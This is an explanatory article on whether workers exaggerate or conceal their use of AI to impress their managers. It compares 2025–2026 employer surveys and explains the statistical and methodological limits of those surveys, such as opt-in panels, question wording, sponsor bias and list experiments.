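# Do workers exaggerate their AI use to impress their bosses? The November 2026 survey and the evidence around it

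## What did the November 2026 survey report?

In autumn 2026, news outlets ran several stories about employees who mislead their managers about artificial intelligence (AI). Some employees overstate how much they use AI or gain from it, while others use it without saying so. On 9 November, the technology news site TechRadar published one of these stories, *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026). It reported a survey of workers who feel pushed to use AI and to show it off to their managers "even when it slows them down". The article's one-line summary is blunter: "Employees are lying about how much AI has helped them."

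Neither the headline nor the summary gives the survey's sponsor, country, fieldwork dates, sample size, question wording or a single percentage. "Employees are lying" could describe a survey in which one respondent in twenty admitted to it, or one in which half did. "Pressure" might mean a written rule from head office, or only a feeling that one's colleagues are getting ahead. The workers might be American office staff or programmers in six countries. It is also unclear whether respondents were reporting their own lies or their colleagues'. The survey might have asked "Have you ever overstated how much AI helped you?" or "Do people at your company overstate how much AI helps them?", and an editor could summarise either result with the same line. Knowing the sponsor would help too, since firms that sell workplace software or staffing services pay for most surveys on the subject. Without these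 details, Hale's story is some evidence that the behaviour exists but no evidence of how common it is.

Several other stories from October and November 2026 look almost the same, but their figures can't replace the missing ones. *Many developers are using AI just to show off to their boss* (Cawley, 2026), published by TechRadar on 7 October, is about software developers. *Employees are faking using AI at work to impress their bosses* (Hale, 2026), published on 12 October, covers workers who fake their AI use out of fear. *Millions of employees are 'faking it' at work under AI pressure* (Tilo, 2026), published on 3 November, covers a report on exaggerated skills and knowledge. *Faking it* (McEachran, 2026), a feature published on 24 November by the business-technology site IT Pro, draws on a survey that Visier, a workforce-analytics firm, released at the end of September, so those figures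 don't come from the November survey. The stories also differ in subject. The summary of Hale's article concerns lies about whether people use AI, whereas the November summary concerns lies about how much it helped them.

### AI at work in late 2026

In these stories, "AI" mostly means generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. An office worker may use it through a chat window, a button inside an e-mail or word-processing program, or an agent, a program that takes a goal and works through several steps towards it without further instructions. People often use AI for simple tasks such as finding a fact, drafting a letter or cutting a long document down to a page. Frequent users told the polling company Gallup that they spend less time searching and writing since they began using AI at work, though most noticed no change in how much they collaborate or in the mental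 effort their work takes (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*).

In *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), a study by SHRM, the professional association for human-resources staff, 41% of workers report using AI in their work. That figure can include both someone who has AI open all day and someone who has asked a chatbot for help with three letters since January.

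Because of that looseness, a good deal of overstatement can happen without anyone lying. The writer of the three letters could truthfully answer "yes" to "Do you use AI at work?", but the answer might still mislead a manager, depending on what the manager takes it to mean.

### Exaggeration, concealment and performance

The Gallup and SHRM findings are self-reports, which means they rely on what people say about their own behaviour rather than on usage logs, the records software keeps of what a worker did and when. People answer pollsters and managers under very different conditions, and the same person may give each a different answer.

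Exaggeration means telling others that one uses AI more, knows it better or gains more from it than is true. A worker can exaggerate one of these without the others. Hale's November summary is about gain, while the Visier survey combines use and knowledge in one question. McEachran gives the survey's result as the share of workers who admit exaggerating their AI "usage or expertise", so it counts a person who uses AI constantly but badly, and pretends to be good at it, together with a person who never uses it but claims to.

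Some workers do the opposite of exaggerating and hide or play down their AI use. Four days after Hale's story, TechRadar published *Younger workers are hiding AI usage from bosses* (Cawley, 2026), about younger staff trying to keep their jobs. A milder form of concealment is simply not mentioning AI's help. In the survey behind Euronews' *Workers say AI makes them look more skilled than they are* (2026), 39% of workers admitted to handing in AI-assisted work without disclosing the help, and 30% had let others praise them for something that AI largely made. Euronews points out that most workplaces don't require disclosure, so many of these people broke no rule and may not have thought they were hiding anything.

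Workers can make themselves look good either by exaggerating their AI use or by concealing it. Exaggerating gets them credit for keeping up with the times, while concealing gets them credit for their own ability. The same person might do both with different listeners, so a rise in one doesn't prove a fall in the other.

Performative AI use, the loosest of these terms, means using AI, or claiming to, mainly so that others see it. McEachran reports that Visier uses "performative AI" more narrowly, to mean that employees overstate their skills because they think their employers want to hear it. The wider sense is more useful because it includes behaviour that involves no false statement. For example, an employee might write a memo herself and then run it through the company's AI assistant, changing nothing, so that she is included in the monthly count of users. The log would correctly record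 that she used AI, but her manager would be wrong to conclude that the assistant helped with the memo.

### Four claims in one headline

Hale's headline and summary combine at least four claims: that workers feel pressure to use AI, that they use it even when it is slower, that they overstate how much they use it, and that they overstate how much it helped. The headline supports the first most directly. It could mean that workers feel pressure both to use AI and to show off, or that they feel pressure to use AI and do show off. "Even when it slows them down" suggests that people do use AI when it is slower, but not how often. The claim that workers overstate their use isn't explicit in either line and has to be inferred from "show off", which could equally describe displaying real use. The summary is explicit only about overstating how much AI helped.

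An example shows how far apart these claims are. Maria works in an accounts department and writes a summary of overdue invoices every Friday. By hand the job takes her 40 minutes. Her company has bought an AI assistant that can draft it. Here are four different versions of Maria's year:

- Her manager asks at every team meeting who has been using the assistant. Maria feels the push, goes on writing by hand and says so. She is under pressure, and that is all.
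- Nobody asks. Maria tries the assistant out of curiosity and needs 55 minutes, because she has to check every figure in the draft. She keeps at it for a few weeks to learn how it works and tells anyone interested that it is slower. She uses AI at a cost in time, with no pressure and no false report.
- Nobody asks, the assistant takes the same 40 minutes as writing by hand, and Maria has used it twice since January. Over lunch she tells a colleague that she uses it every Friday, adding (truthfully) that it saves her no time. She has overstated her use and nothing else.
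- Maria does use the assistant every Friday, as everybody knows, and it brings the job down to 35 minutes. Without any prompting she tells her manager that it now takes ten. She has overstated the help.

Hale's headline and summary invite readers to combine most of these in one person. On that reading, Maria feels pressure to use the assistant, uses it, spends 55 minutes on the task, and reports spending ten. Her manager then believes that the company gains 30 minutes every Friday when it loses 15, an error of 45 minutes a week for one employee and one task.

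An employer could quickly disprove the lunchtime boast with a usage log. The log would be of little use against Maria's claim about ten minutes, because it would show her opening the assistant every Friday, as she said, but not how long the job takes by hand. This makes the behaviour in Hale's November summary harder for an employer to detect than the behaviour in the October one. To check Maria's claim, an employer would have to time the work with and without the assistant, or at least look at what she does with the half hour she has supposedly gained.

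BetaNews' *Some employees feel so pressured to use AI, they're pretending they are* covers a 2025 survey for Howdy.com, a staffing firm, that asked about these things separately. In that survey, 22% of professionals reported pressure to use AI, 16% had pretended to use it, and a third said that AI can take as much time as traditional methods, especially once they count learning the tool and verifying its results. These totals don't show how many people gave more than one of these answers. The share who felt pressure and also pretended could be anything from zero to 16%. Unless the survey's makers publish the overlap, a headline that joins such results with "and" describes the workforce as a whole and may not be true of any single worker. The same would apply to the November survey if it asked its questions separately.

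Pressure to use AI, in particular, is a poor proxy for lying about using it, because so many people report feeling pressured. For a 2026 report, the software company GoTo and the research firm Workplace Intelligence surveyed 2,500 employees and IT leaders around the world. According to the South African news site IT-Online, 60% of the employees said they feel pressured to use AI tools to boost their productivity. In the SHRM study, the figure was 45% among entry-level and early-career professionals. Some of these people presumably respond by learning to use the tools, as their employers intended. Others carry on as before, as Maria does in the first version.

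To lie about how much AI helped, Maria has to know how much it helped, and plenty of people don't. In *AI Isn't Breaking Work. It's Already Broken*, Newport discusses a survey of 6,000 digital workers who said AI saved them 11 hours a week on average, although only 13% of them reported any improvement in their company's performance. Newport relays three explanations that Hinds gave when discussing the survey, and two of them involve miscounting. Workers leave out the time they spend waiting for AI agents to finish, and they often ignore what they lose by switching between tools (60% had run queries across several in search of a better answer). Only the third explanation, "workplace theater", involves putting on a show for bosses and colleagues. If Maria counts the ten minutes she spends typing instructions but forgets the 45 she spends waiting and checking, she will report in good faith that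 she saved half an hour, which is an exaggeration but not a lie.

In *Workers are lying less about AI*, an August 2026 article for the business magazine Fortune, Lichtenberg (2026) reported on a survey by WalkMe, whose software guides staff through other programs. The survey found that employees had largely stopped faking AI expertise, which seems at odds with the autumn's headlines. WalkMe's chief executive, Dan Adika, declined to call this progress and suggested that unearned confidence had replaced the faking. His firm has an interest in the view that staff need more guidance than they think, but his explanation is plausible. A worker who sincerely overrates her own skill would answer "no" to a question about faking it and still give her manager an inflated account.

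## How many workers say they exaggerate?

In surveys by five organisations in 2025 and 2026, between 16% and 63% of workers admitted to exaggerating about AI. The figures vary mostly because the surveys asked about different acts. When two or three surveys asked about much the same act, their results were often within a few percentage points of each other. The highest figures come from surveys that counted several kinds of exaggeration together.

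### Pretending to use AI, or to be good at it

The 16% comes from Howdy.com, a firm that, according to eWeek, connects Latin American software engineers with businesses. Its *AI Productivity Statistics* (2025) surveyed 1,047 full-time workers in June 2025, all of whom said they used AI, and 16% said they sometimes pretend to use it. Most of the sample (59%) used AI at least daily, so the pretenders were presumably claiming to have used it on occasions when they hadn't. The survey would have missed the most complete form of pretence, by workers who never use AI but tell their bosses they do, provided those workers answered the screening question honestly.

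Ten months later GCheck, a company that sells background checks and other staff screening, asked about almost the same act. Its *The Automation Anxiety Report* (2026) covers 1,500 full-time US workers who answered online on 21 and 22 April 2026, after passing a qualifying question about their familiarity with AI. 19% said they had acted as if they were using AI when they were not.

More workers admit to exaggerating when surveys ask about their skill with AI. In the GCheck survey, 31% said they had exaggerated their experience with AI tools. In WalkMe's *The AI Confidence Trap* (2026), 33% said they had pretended to be more skilled with AI than they were. The polling firm Propeller Insights ran that survey from 10 to 20 June 2026 among 2,037 US workers who use AI on the job. *Nearly 1 in 3 Canadians admit to exaggerating AI skills at work* (Wilson, 2026) reports a February TD Bank survey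 of 2,501 Canadians, in which 32% said they had overstated their AI abilities at work. The three results must be this close partly by luck, since the samples differ in country and in how much their members use AI. Still, "about a third" is the best-supported figure here, and one of the three sponsors is a bank, which has less to gain from an alarming result than a firm selling AI guidance or staff screening.

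The number of workers who admit to overstating their AI skills depends a good deal on the verb in the question. GCheck also asked respondents whether they had explicitly lied about having AI skills, and 16% said yes, about half as many as said they had exaggerated their experience. Someone who tells her manager she is "pretty comfortable" with a program she has opened twice could admit to exaggerating but deny lying.

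Questions about meetings give less consistent results. In WalkMe's June survey, 28.3% said they had pretended to know AI in a meeting, while 40% of GCheck's respondents said they had spoken confidently about AI in meetings to avoid appearing behind. GCheck's wording is softer and, taken alone, would cover a competent user who spoke up to avoid looking slow. GCheck's press release, *63% of Workers Admit to Exaggerating AI Skills* (2026), introduces the list of acts as things workers did to seem more knowledgeable about AI than they are. If the questionnaire did the same, competent users should not have selected this item, though some may not have read the introduction closely.

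### Figures that combine several acts

GCheck's 63% is the share of workers who admitted to at least one of seven acts. Four are described above (acting as if using AI, exaggerating experience, lying outright and talking confidently in meetings). The other three are letting others assume they had stronger skills (33%), claiming AI-assisted work as entirely their own (25%) and volunteering for AI tasks they weren't qualified to do (18%). The seven shares add up to 182%, so workers who admitted to any of these acts admitted to nearly three on average.

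Workers who take credit for AI-assisted work are hiding AI's part in it, so that item doesn't measure exaggeration. Without it, the total would be somewhere between 40%, the share who ticked the meeting item, and 63%. GCheck doesn't publish the answers needed to narrow this range. It sorts the list by seriousness, and classes the confident talk, the uncorrected assumptions and the exaggerated experience as "impression management". The figure in "63% have lied or exaggerated" covers workers who did either, so it doesn't show that most workers tell lies about AI. The Miami Herald article *The AI skills bubble* gives the same figure, but GCheck produced the article, so it doesn't confirm the finding.

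Visier's 48% combines fewer things. It covers exaggeration of both use and expertise and, as McEachran adds, to both colleagues and leaders. It fits reasonably well with the surveys that measure use and skill separately. If about 19% of workers exaggerate their use and 33% their skill, a question covering both should catch between 33% and 52% of workers. The figure would be 33% if everyone who exaggerates their use also exaggerates their skill, and 52% if nobody does both. Visier's result is near the top of that range, perhaps because few people do both or because people admit to exaggerating more easily when a question gives them two ways of saying yes.

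A second Visier figure needs correcting. McEachran writes that 45% feel under pressure to use AI tools "even if they're confident in doing so". A Hungarian news item, PCWPlus' *A dolgozók úgy tesznek, mintha használnák az AI-t, hogy lenyűgözzék a főnöküket*, reports that 45% feel pressured to use AI but aren't sure they can use it effectively, which makes more sense. It adds that the 1,000 respondents were full-time US employees. Both accounts are second-hand, but a missing "not" in the English one would explain the difference. The 22% in Howdy.com's survey are a similar group, since they felt pressured to use AI in situations they were unsure about.

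The 36% in the staffing company Addison Group's survey, which Tilo covered in November, are people who had exaggerated knowledge, skills or experience of any kind because they felt pressure to stay competitive or appear capable. An applicant who described his school Spanish as fluent would count. The survey doesn't measure claims about AI. In the closest item, 17% had pretended to know how to use "a technology or tool", which could be a spreadsheet. Tilo also writes that "among those who 'faked' it", 47% had exaggerated, but everyone in that group had exaggerated by definition. Probably 47% of all respondents had exaggerated for some reason and 36% had done so under pressure, but the article is unclear.

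The table groups the results by act. Hale's November story has no row, for want of a figure.

| What respondents admitted | Survey | Date | Sample | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes pretending to use AI | Howdy.com | June 2025 | 1,047 full-time US workers who use AI | 16% |
| Acting as if using AI when not | GCheck | April 2026 | 1,500 full-time US workers familiar with AI | 19% |
| Explicitly lying about having AI skills | GCheck | April 2026 | as above | 16% |
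| Exaggerating experience with AI tools | GCheck | April 2026 | as above | 31% |
| Overstating AI abilities at work | TD Bank | February 2026 | 2,501 Canadians | 32% |
| Pretending to be more skilled with AI | WalkMe | June 2026 | 2,037 US workers who use AI | 33% |
| Pretending to know AI in a meeting | WalkMe | July 2025 | 1,000 US workers who use AI | 45.2% |
| Pretending to know AI in a meeting | WalkMe | June 2026 | 2,037 US workers who use AI | 28.3% |
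| Speaking confidently about AI in meetings to avoid appearing behind | GCheck | April 2026 | 1,500, as above | 40% |
| Exaggerating AI use or expertise | Visier | released September 2026 | 1,000 full-time US employees | 48% |
| At least one of seven acts | GCheck | April 2026 | 1,500, as above | 63% |
| Exaggerating any knowledge, skills or experience under pressure (not specific to AI) | Addison Group | reported November 2026 | US workers | 36% |

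Most entries in the first column are paraphrases, because WalkMe's release and the news coverage of the Visier, TD Bank and Addison Group surveys give summaries instead of the exact questions. GCheck does publish its answer options.

The surveys' dates explain little of the difference between their results. Howdy.com and WalkMe both surveyed US workers who use AI, within about six weeks of each other in 2025. Howdy.com asked about pretending to use AI and got 16%, while WalkMe asked about pretending to know AI in front of colleagues and got 45.2%. The mix of ages matters even less, at least in GCheck's data. Only 9% of its sample was under 30, the age group most likely to admit exaggerating. If that share were 20% and each age group answered as before, the overall percentage would rise by about two points.

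### Who exaggerates, and the reasons they give

In every survey that gives results by age, young workers are more likely to admit exaggerating. WalkMe found that 45% of Generation Z, the youngest workers, had pretended to be more skilled with AI than they were, compared with 13% of baby boomers, the oldest. In the GCheck survey, the share who admitted to any of the seven acts falls from 80% of workers under 30 to 70% of those aged 30 to 45, 55% of those aged 46 to 61 and 53% of those 62 and over. The 80% figure, which made the headlines, is based on only 132 people, and GCheck gives it a margin of error of 8.5 points.

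Outright lying follows a different age pattern. GCheck's figures are 29% for workers under 30, 24% for those aged 30 to 45, then 6% and 8% for the two older groups. The survey had few young respondents, so the five-point gap between the two youngest groups could easily be chance. The drop from 24% to 6% is less likely to be chance because each of those groups had more than 500 people. The main divide is therefore at about age 45, and a manager who expects only new graduates to invent AI skills would overlook workers in their 30s and early 40s.

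The age gap may not have much to do with AI. Addison Group found that 51% of Generation Z had exaggerated knowledge, skills or experience of any kind, so some of the apparent bluffing about AI could reflect a general habit among people still building a career, or a greater willingness to admit exaggerating in a survey. Other differences are smaller or less well documented. In the GCheck survey, 70% of men and 55% of women admitted to at least one act. Senior people exaggerate too. Woollacott (2026), in *‘Pretending leaves you with the same unanswered question tomorrow’*, reported research in which nearly one in four UK business leaders exaggerated their AI skills.

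Some workers also describe their AI use differently to different people. In WalkMe's 2025 survey, as Fortune (2025) reported, 28.4% of Generation Z exaggerated their AI use to some people and 13.5% played it down to others. In WalkMe's 2026 survey, 31% of Generation Z said their pretending had caused a real problem at work, such as a missed deadline or a bad decision, compared with 7% of baby boomers. If those are shares of each whole generation, as WalkMe's wording suggests, about two thirds of the Generation Z workers who pretended reported such a problem, as did about half of the baby boomers who pretended.

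GCheck asked the 952 people who admitted to at least one act why they did it:

- 76% planned to build the skills over time.
- 70% believed that most people in their industry exaggerate too.
- 57% felt pressure to appear capable with AI.
- 53% feared losing their job in a difficult labour market.
- 52% felt they had no choice or feared that others would see them as replaceable.
- 52% hadn't received proper training.
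- 48% believed their employer had no reliable way to check.
- 46% feared their employer would fire them if they seemed to lack AI skills.

These shares add up to 454%, so the average respondent agreed with four or five of the eight reasons. The list is therefore a poor guide to which reason led them to exaggerate. Some items, such as the lack of training, describe a circumstance more than a motive, and "I plan to learn it" is a flattering reason to give.

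GCheck's list, though, is better evidence than Visier's survey that workers exaggerate for fear of dismissal. The line under McEachran's headline attributes the exaggeration to fear of job loss, but his article reports that 24% of workers named potential job losses among their top concerns, ahead of higher performance expectations (13%) and fewer chances to advance (12%). Those figures cover employees' worries about AI and don't show that the worried employees are the ones who exaggerate. McEachran also cites Andrea Derler, Visier's principal of research, who says employees are more likely to put on a show when their employer has an AI mandate or when they feel that managers judge them on how they engage with the tools. The article gives no numbers comparing workplaces with and without a mandate.

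In Visier's other results, as PCWPlus reports them, workers had little faith in their managers' understanding of AI. Only 28% thought their bosses really understood how it was used at work, and 33% thought their bosses knew how much training employees needed. When asked how their company would measure AI's effects, 32% said it had no clear plan and another 27% doubted that it had one.

An exaggerated claim is also unlikely to be tested. According to GCheck, 64% of workers said their employer had never tried to verify their AI skills, 26% said it had tested or evaluated them, and the rest didn't know. The subheading of GCheck's press release changes this to "64% of employers never verify", but a share of workers isn't a share of employers, because one company can employ many workers. The mistake favors GCheck's business, which is selling verification. Some employers may also check in ways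 their staff don't notice. GCheck also reports that 29% of workers would describe their qualifications more honestly if employers announced in advance what they would check, while 13% would overstate them regardless.

### Did exaggeration fall in 2026?

Of these sponsors, only WalkMe has published the same measures for two years, and both fell. In 2026, 28.3% of workers said they had bluffed about knowing AI during a meeting, down from 45.2% the year before, and the share who said they had passed off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% to 32.5%. The second measure is about hiding AI use, so its fall has no direct bearing on exaggeration. WalkMe's parent company seems to have interpreted it that way at first, since SAP (2025) described what looks like the same result, rounded to 49%, as the share of workers who had hidden their AI use to avoid judgment.

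The 17-point drop on the question about meetings is far more than chance would produce between random samples of 1,000 and 2,037 people, where the margin on the difference is a little under four points. It is also strange because WalkMe reports the share who "have pretended". If the question has no time limit, anyone who had pretended by July 2025 still counts in June 2026, so the share can fall only if new people dilute it or if earlier pretenders leave, forget or change their answer. Dilution alone would require the number of workers using AI to grow by about 60% in eleven months, with none of the newcomers ever bluffing in a meeting. More likely, people answered for the recent past, whatever the question said, or the two samples differed in some way other than the year. WalkMe's release doesn't print the question, so an outsider can't tell.

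Even if the fall is real, it doesn't contradict the autumn reports, because a behaviour can become less common and still be very common. The autumn headlines describe how common exaggeration is, while Lichtenberg's "lying less" describes a change in one narrower act. Neither account of Visier's survey gives an earlier figure to compare with its 48%. WalkMe's question about pretending to be more skilled is the closest to Visier's, but it has no published 2025 figure, so WalkMe's survey can't show whether that kind of exaggeration rose or fell.

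Dan Adika's explanation is that unearned confidence has replaced faking. The evidence comes from WalkMe's 2026 survey, in which 90% of workers said they feel confident using AI, but only about a quarter said they get a working result at the first attempt, and 50.2% said they had at some point spent more time getting AI to do a job than doing it by hand would have taken. I would expect the same answers from competent workers if "confident" means knowing that a first draft usually needs another round, since a single such experience is enough to be counted in the 50.2%. WalkMe's release also gives no confidence figure for 2025, which is needed to show that confidence has replaced faking.

 

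Adika also argued from company accounts. According to Lichtenberg, he imagined a firm whose 50,000 employees each save an hour a week, or about 200,000 hours a month in total, and asked where the four or five million dollars in savings had gone. That is a fair question about the firm's finances, but it doesn't show that employees misjudge their own skill. Saved time shows up in the accounts only if the company pays for fewer hours or uses the time to produce something it can sell, not if a worker who finishes early on Friday spends the time clearing her inbox.

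WalkMe's own age figures also fit the theory badly. If sincere confidence were replacing pretence, the most confident workers should report the least pretending, but Generation Z is the most confident group, at 94.1%, and reports the most pretending. KJ Kusch, WalkMe's field technology chief, told Channel Dive, in remarks that CIO Dive published, that among young workers "it's not so much pretending" as not knowing what they don't know. Yet 45% of them said they had pretended. Sincere overconfidence can't explain those answers, though it may well exist alongside the faking, in other workers or in the same workers at other times.

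In TD Bank's survey, 32% of Canadian respondents said they had overstated their AI abilities at work. Overconfidence is unlikely to explain this, since three quarters of all respondents graded their own AI skills at C or lower and only 4% gave themselves an A. A simpler explanation for the fall in WalkMe's figure is that some of the people who bluffed in meetings in 2025 have since learned to use the tools, as three quarters of GCheck's exaggerators said they intended to. Neither WalkMe nor GCheck tested anyone's skill, so we can't tell from their surveys which workers learned and which only think they did.

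## How far can these surveys be trusted?

A figure like Visier's 48% depends on who answered, how the sponsor worded and released the survey, and whether people told the truth. Some errors in these areas make exaggeration look more common than it is, and others make it look less common.

### Who answers

Surveys that companies commission usually draw on an opt-in panel, a group of people who signed up to answer questionnaires, mostly for a small reward. For a random sample, a pollster picks entries by chance from a list that covers nearly everybody, such as a country's postal addresses, and tries to persuade those people to take part. AAPOR (2022), the professional association of American pollsters, attributes the popularity of opt-in panels to the rising cost of random samples.

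Press releases often quote a margin of error. If 48% of 1,000 people say yes, the margin is 3.1 percentage points, so the range runs from about 45% to 51%. The calculation multiplies the share who said yes by the share who said no (0.48 × 0.52 = 0.2496), divides by 1,000 and takes the square root, which gives 0.0158, or about 1.6 points. The margin is 1.96 times that, because 95 out of 100 random samples give a figure that close to the true one.

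The formula covers only chance differences between a sample and the population. If a panel attracts people who are unusually keen on new technology, surveying 100,000 of them would shrink the margin to 0.3 points but leave the bias unchanged. AAPOR therefore ties the margin of sampling error to random samples in *Understanding a "credibility interval"* (2012). Sponsors still report one for samples that aren't random. Omni Calculator, a website of online calculators, gives a 3% margin in *1 in 4 Workers Secretly Avoid AI at Work* (2026), its survey of 918 US workers from Prolific, where people sign up for paid research.

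Panel bias can be larger than the published margin of error. In *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* (2023), Pew Research Center put the same questions to three random-sample panels and three opt-in samples, 29,937 US adults in all. It then compared the answers with 28 facts known from government data. The opt-in samples were off by an average of 5.8 percentage points and the random ones by 2.6. For adults under 30, the opt-in error was 11.2 points. Dutwin (2025) acknowledges that opt-in surveys often come close to national benchmarks but finds them less stable for subgroups. Dutwin has a competing interest, because he runs a random-sample panel at the research organisation NORC.

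Much of the opt-in error comes from people who click through as many surveys as they can to collect the rewards. For *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Pew asked 11,114 opt-in respondents four trap questions in November 2024. Of these respondents, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, 6% said they used a social network that Pew had invented, and 18% fell for at least one trap. Pew also found that 7% answered yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated yes/no questions.

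Respondents who say yes to anything most distort figures about uncommon behaviour. If they made up 7% of each sample, Howdy.com's 16% for pretending to use AI would fall to about 10% of the genuine respondents, since (0.16 − 0.07) / 0.93 = 0.097. Visier's 48% would fall only to 44%. These corrections may be too large, because many survey firms screen out suspicious answers before they publish.

The age pattern needs more caution because bogus respondents often claim to be under 30. They may do this because pollsters are short of young people and the claim helps them qualify. Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud* describes a YouGov/Economist poll in which 20% of respondents under 30 said they believed the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew tried to replicate the result with a random sample by mail, it got 3%. GCheck's finding that 80% of workers under 30 exaggerate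 could be partly due to the same problem. But GCheck also found that outright lying fell from 24% to 6% after about age 45, and that drop is too large for bogus answers alone to explain at the rates Pew found.

Genuine respondents can be unrepresentative too. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) surveyed 960 people on Prolific, where the study was advertised as "Generative AI Perceptions and Attitudes", and 85% of them had used ChatGPT. The paper suggests that the title may have attracted people interested in AI, and that Prolific's members may know more about technology than the public does. A survey about AI at work may likewise miss workers who never think about AI and have no reason to bluff about it. Their absence probably pushes the figures up, as bogus answers do.

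Opt-in panels also differ greatly from one another. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) asked people at the end of a survey whether they had used AI to fill it in. Nobody on Prolific said yes, but 38.8% of those on Amazon's platform MTurk did. Some of those answers may be false, since people who tick boxes at random will sometimes tick yes.

### Who pays for the survey

GCheck, WalkMe and Visier all benefit if employers worry about what their staff really know, and a survey's sponsor can produce an alarming headline without making up any answers.

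Question order can affect the answers. If a sponsor asks workers whether they fear for their jobs, then whether colleagues are getting ahead of them, and then whether they have ever overstated their skills, they reach the last question having just thought about reasons to bluff. They may then remember, or imagine, more occasions when they did. The order of the answer options matters too. On 13 questions where Pew shuffled the options in its 2024 survey, putting an answer first raised its share by an average of seven percentage points.

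The format of a question can change a result by just as much. Omni Calculator asked about false claims of AI use twice in the same survey. Only 4% ticked "saying they used AI when they hadn't" in a list of ways to resist AI, but 10% said yes when asked directly whether they had ever told someone at work that they used AI for a task they had done themselves. The wording also differed, so the format may not explain the whole gap. In a 2018 experiment with 4,581 adults, Pew Research Center randomly assigned half to tick unpleasant experiences on a list and half to answer yes or no to each one. The share reporting an experience was 7.3 points higher with the yes/no questions, according to MeasuringU's *Comparing Select-All-That-Apply with Two Yes/No Item Formats*.

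Wording can change a survey's result even when the organisation asking has nothing to sell. Until late 2025, the US Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. In November 2025 it changed the question to cover any business function, and the figure rose to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). AAPOR advises pollsters to ask about one concept at a time, but Visier's question covered more than one.

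Selective release is harder to spot because readers see only what the sponsor publishes. GCheck led with the 63% who did at least one of seven things, but could truthfully have led with the 16% who lied outright about their skills. Omni Calculator led with workers who avoid AI and described faking, at 10%, as "rare". A firm that sells AI training could have reported the same figure as "one in ten workers fakes AI use". Use.AI, which sells access to AI models, announced its survey without disclosing how it chose its respondents, according to The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work*. *A Framework to Characterize Reporting on Generative AI Use* (Balayn, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found systematic omissions in what the industry publishes more generally about how people use its products.

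A sponsor's figures can still be accurate. WalkMe's figure for overstated AI skills is close to TD Bank's, and WalkMe also reported a large fall in pretending, although it raised a new worry instead. Sponsors can also take precautions. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* describes its 2026 survey of 1,006 office workers as double-blind, which in market research usually means that respondents don't know who is paying and the sponsor doesn't know who they are. This keeps respondents from trying to please the sponsor, but the sponsor can still choose the questions and the headline. Sponsorship probably inflates headlines more than answers to individual questions, so those answers are safer to use.

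### Whether people admit to lying

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give the answer that makes one look good, even in an anonymous survey. For AI use itself, which answer looks good depends on the audience. A manager who has bought licences wants to hear that staff use them, but other people may think less of a worker who does. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) let 491 people in the UK spend their own money to cut the earnings of others who had finished a counting task. On average, they destroyed 36% of the earnings of those who had relied on AI throughout. Admitting to a lie looks bad to almost any audience, so this bias probably makes surveys understate exaggeration, especially where the question uses a word like "lied".

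One way to reduce misreporting is to ask people about others' behavior. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, surveyed 338 students at the University of Chicago. About 60% said they used AI themselves, compared with 90% when asked about their peers. The researchers think shame explains much of the gap, but students may also overestimate their peers' use because they often see ChatGPT open on other people's laptops.

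Another difficulty is that, as The Hechinger Report describes the result, 90% believed "the average student" uses AI. If 60% of students use AI, the typical student does use it, and the 90% are right. Questions about colleagues have a similar flaw. If ten people in an office all know the same braggart, all ten can truthfully report that a colleague exaggerates, though only one person does. Asking about others therefore tends to give too high a figure, which works better as an upper limit than as an estimate.

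A list experiment still asks people about themselves but hides each person's answer. The researcher shows one group three harmless statements and asks each person how many are true of them, but not which. Another group, chosen at random, sees the same three plus the sensitive one. If the averages are 1.20 and 1.34, the extra 0.14 comes from the sensitive statement, so it must be true of about 14% of people. *Hidden Topics* (2026), which adapts the method to test AI models, notes that list experiments assume that the added statement doesn't change how people answer the others and that people report the total honestly.

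Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used a list experiment to study cheating with AI among Vietnamese undergraduates. No published study seems to have used one to study whether workers exaggerate their AI use to their managers. The nearest recent test is *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which asked 2,500 paid research participants on Prolific whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study there. Of the 504 asked directly, 11.3% said yes. The list experiment, with the other 1,996, gave an estimate of 14.2%, and the difference could easily be chance.

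The list experiment keeps each person's answer secret, which makes its estimate less precise. Its 95% range runs from 9.7% to 18.7%, wider than the range for the direct question even though four times as many people took part. To match the direct question's precision, the list experiment would have needed about 5,200 people, ten times as many as answered the direct question.

Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, hides individual answers with a coin. Each person tosses it in private, says yes on heads whatever the truth is, and answers truthfully on tails. Nobody else can then tell whether a particular person said yes because it was true or because the coin landed heads. Suppose 1,000 people take part and 620 say yes. About 500 tossed heads and had to say yes, so the other 120 or so yeses came from the roughly 500 who tossed tails. That means an estimated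 24% of people (120 out of 500) would truthfully answer yes. The margin of error is about 6 points, compared with 2.6 if all 1,000 had answered a direct question honestly.

People don't always follow the coin-toss instructions. *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (2024) explains that many are reluctant to incriminate themselves falsely. If one in ten of those who toss heads says no anyway, the yeses fall from 62% to 57% and the estimate drops from 24% to 14%. The crosswise model avoids the forced yes by pairing the sensitive statement with a harmless one, such as "I was born in January or February". People say only whether their answers to the two are the same or different. But more people seem to answer at random with this method than with the coin, perhaps because the task is confusing.

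### Checks against usage logs

Sehgal and colleagues also compared the chat histories of a separate group of 408 Prolific members, all at least weekly users of ChatGPT, with 712,930 study submissions. Of these 408, 68.4% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. The two groups aren't directly comparable, since only about 63% of the surveyed members used ChatGPT weekly. But if those 63% behaved like the 408 and nobody else had ever used AI on a study, the true share among those surveyed would still be about 43% (0.63 × 0.684), three times the list experiment's result.

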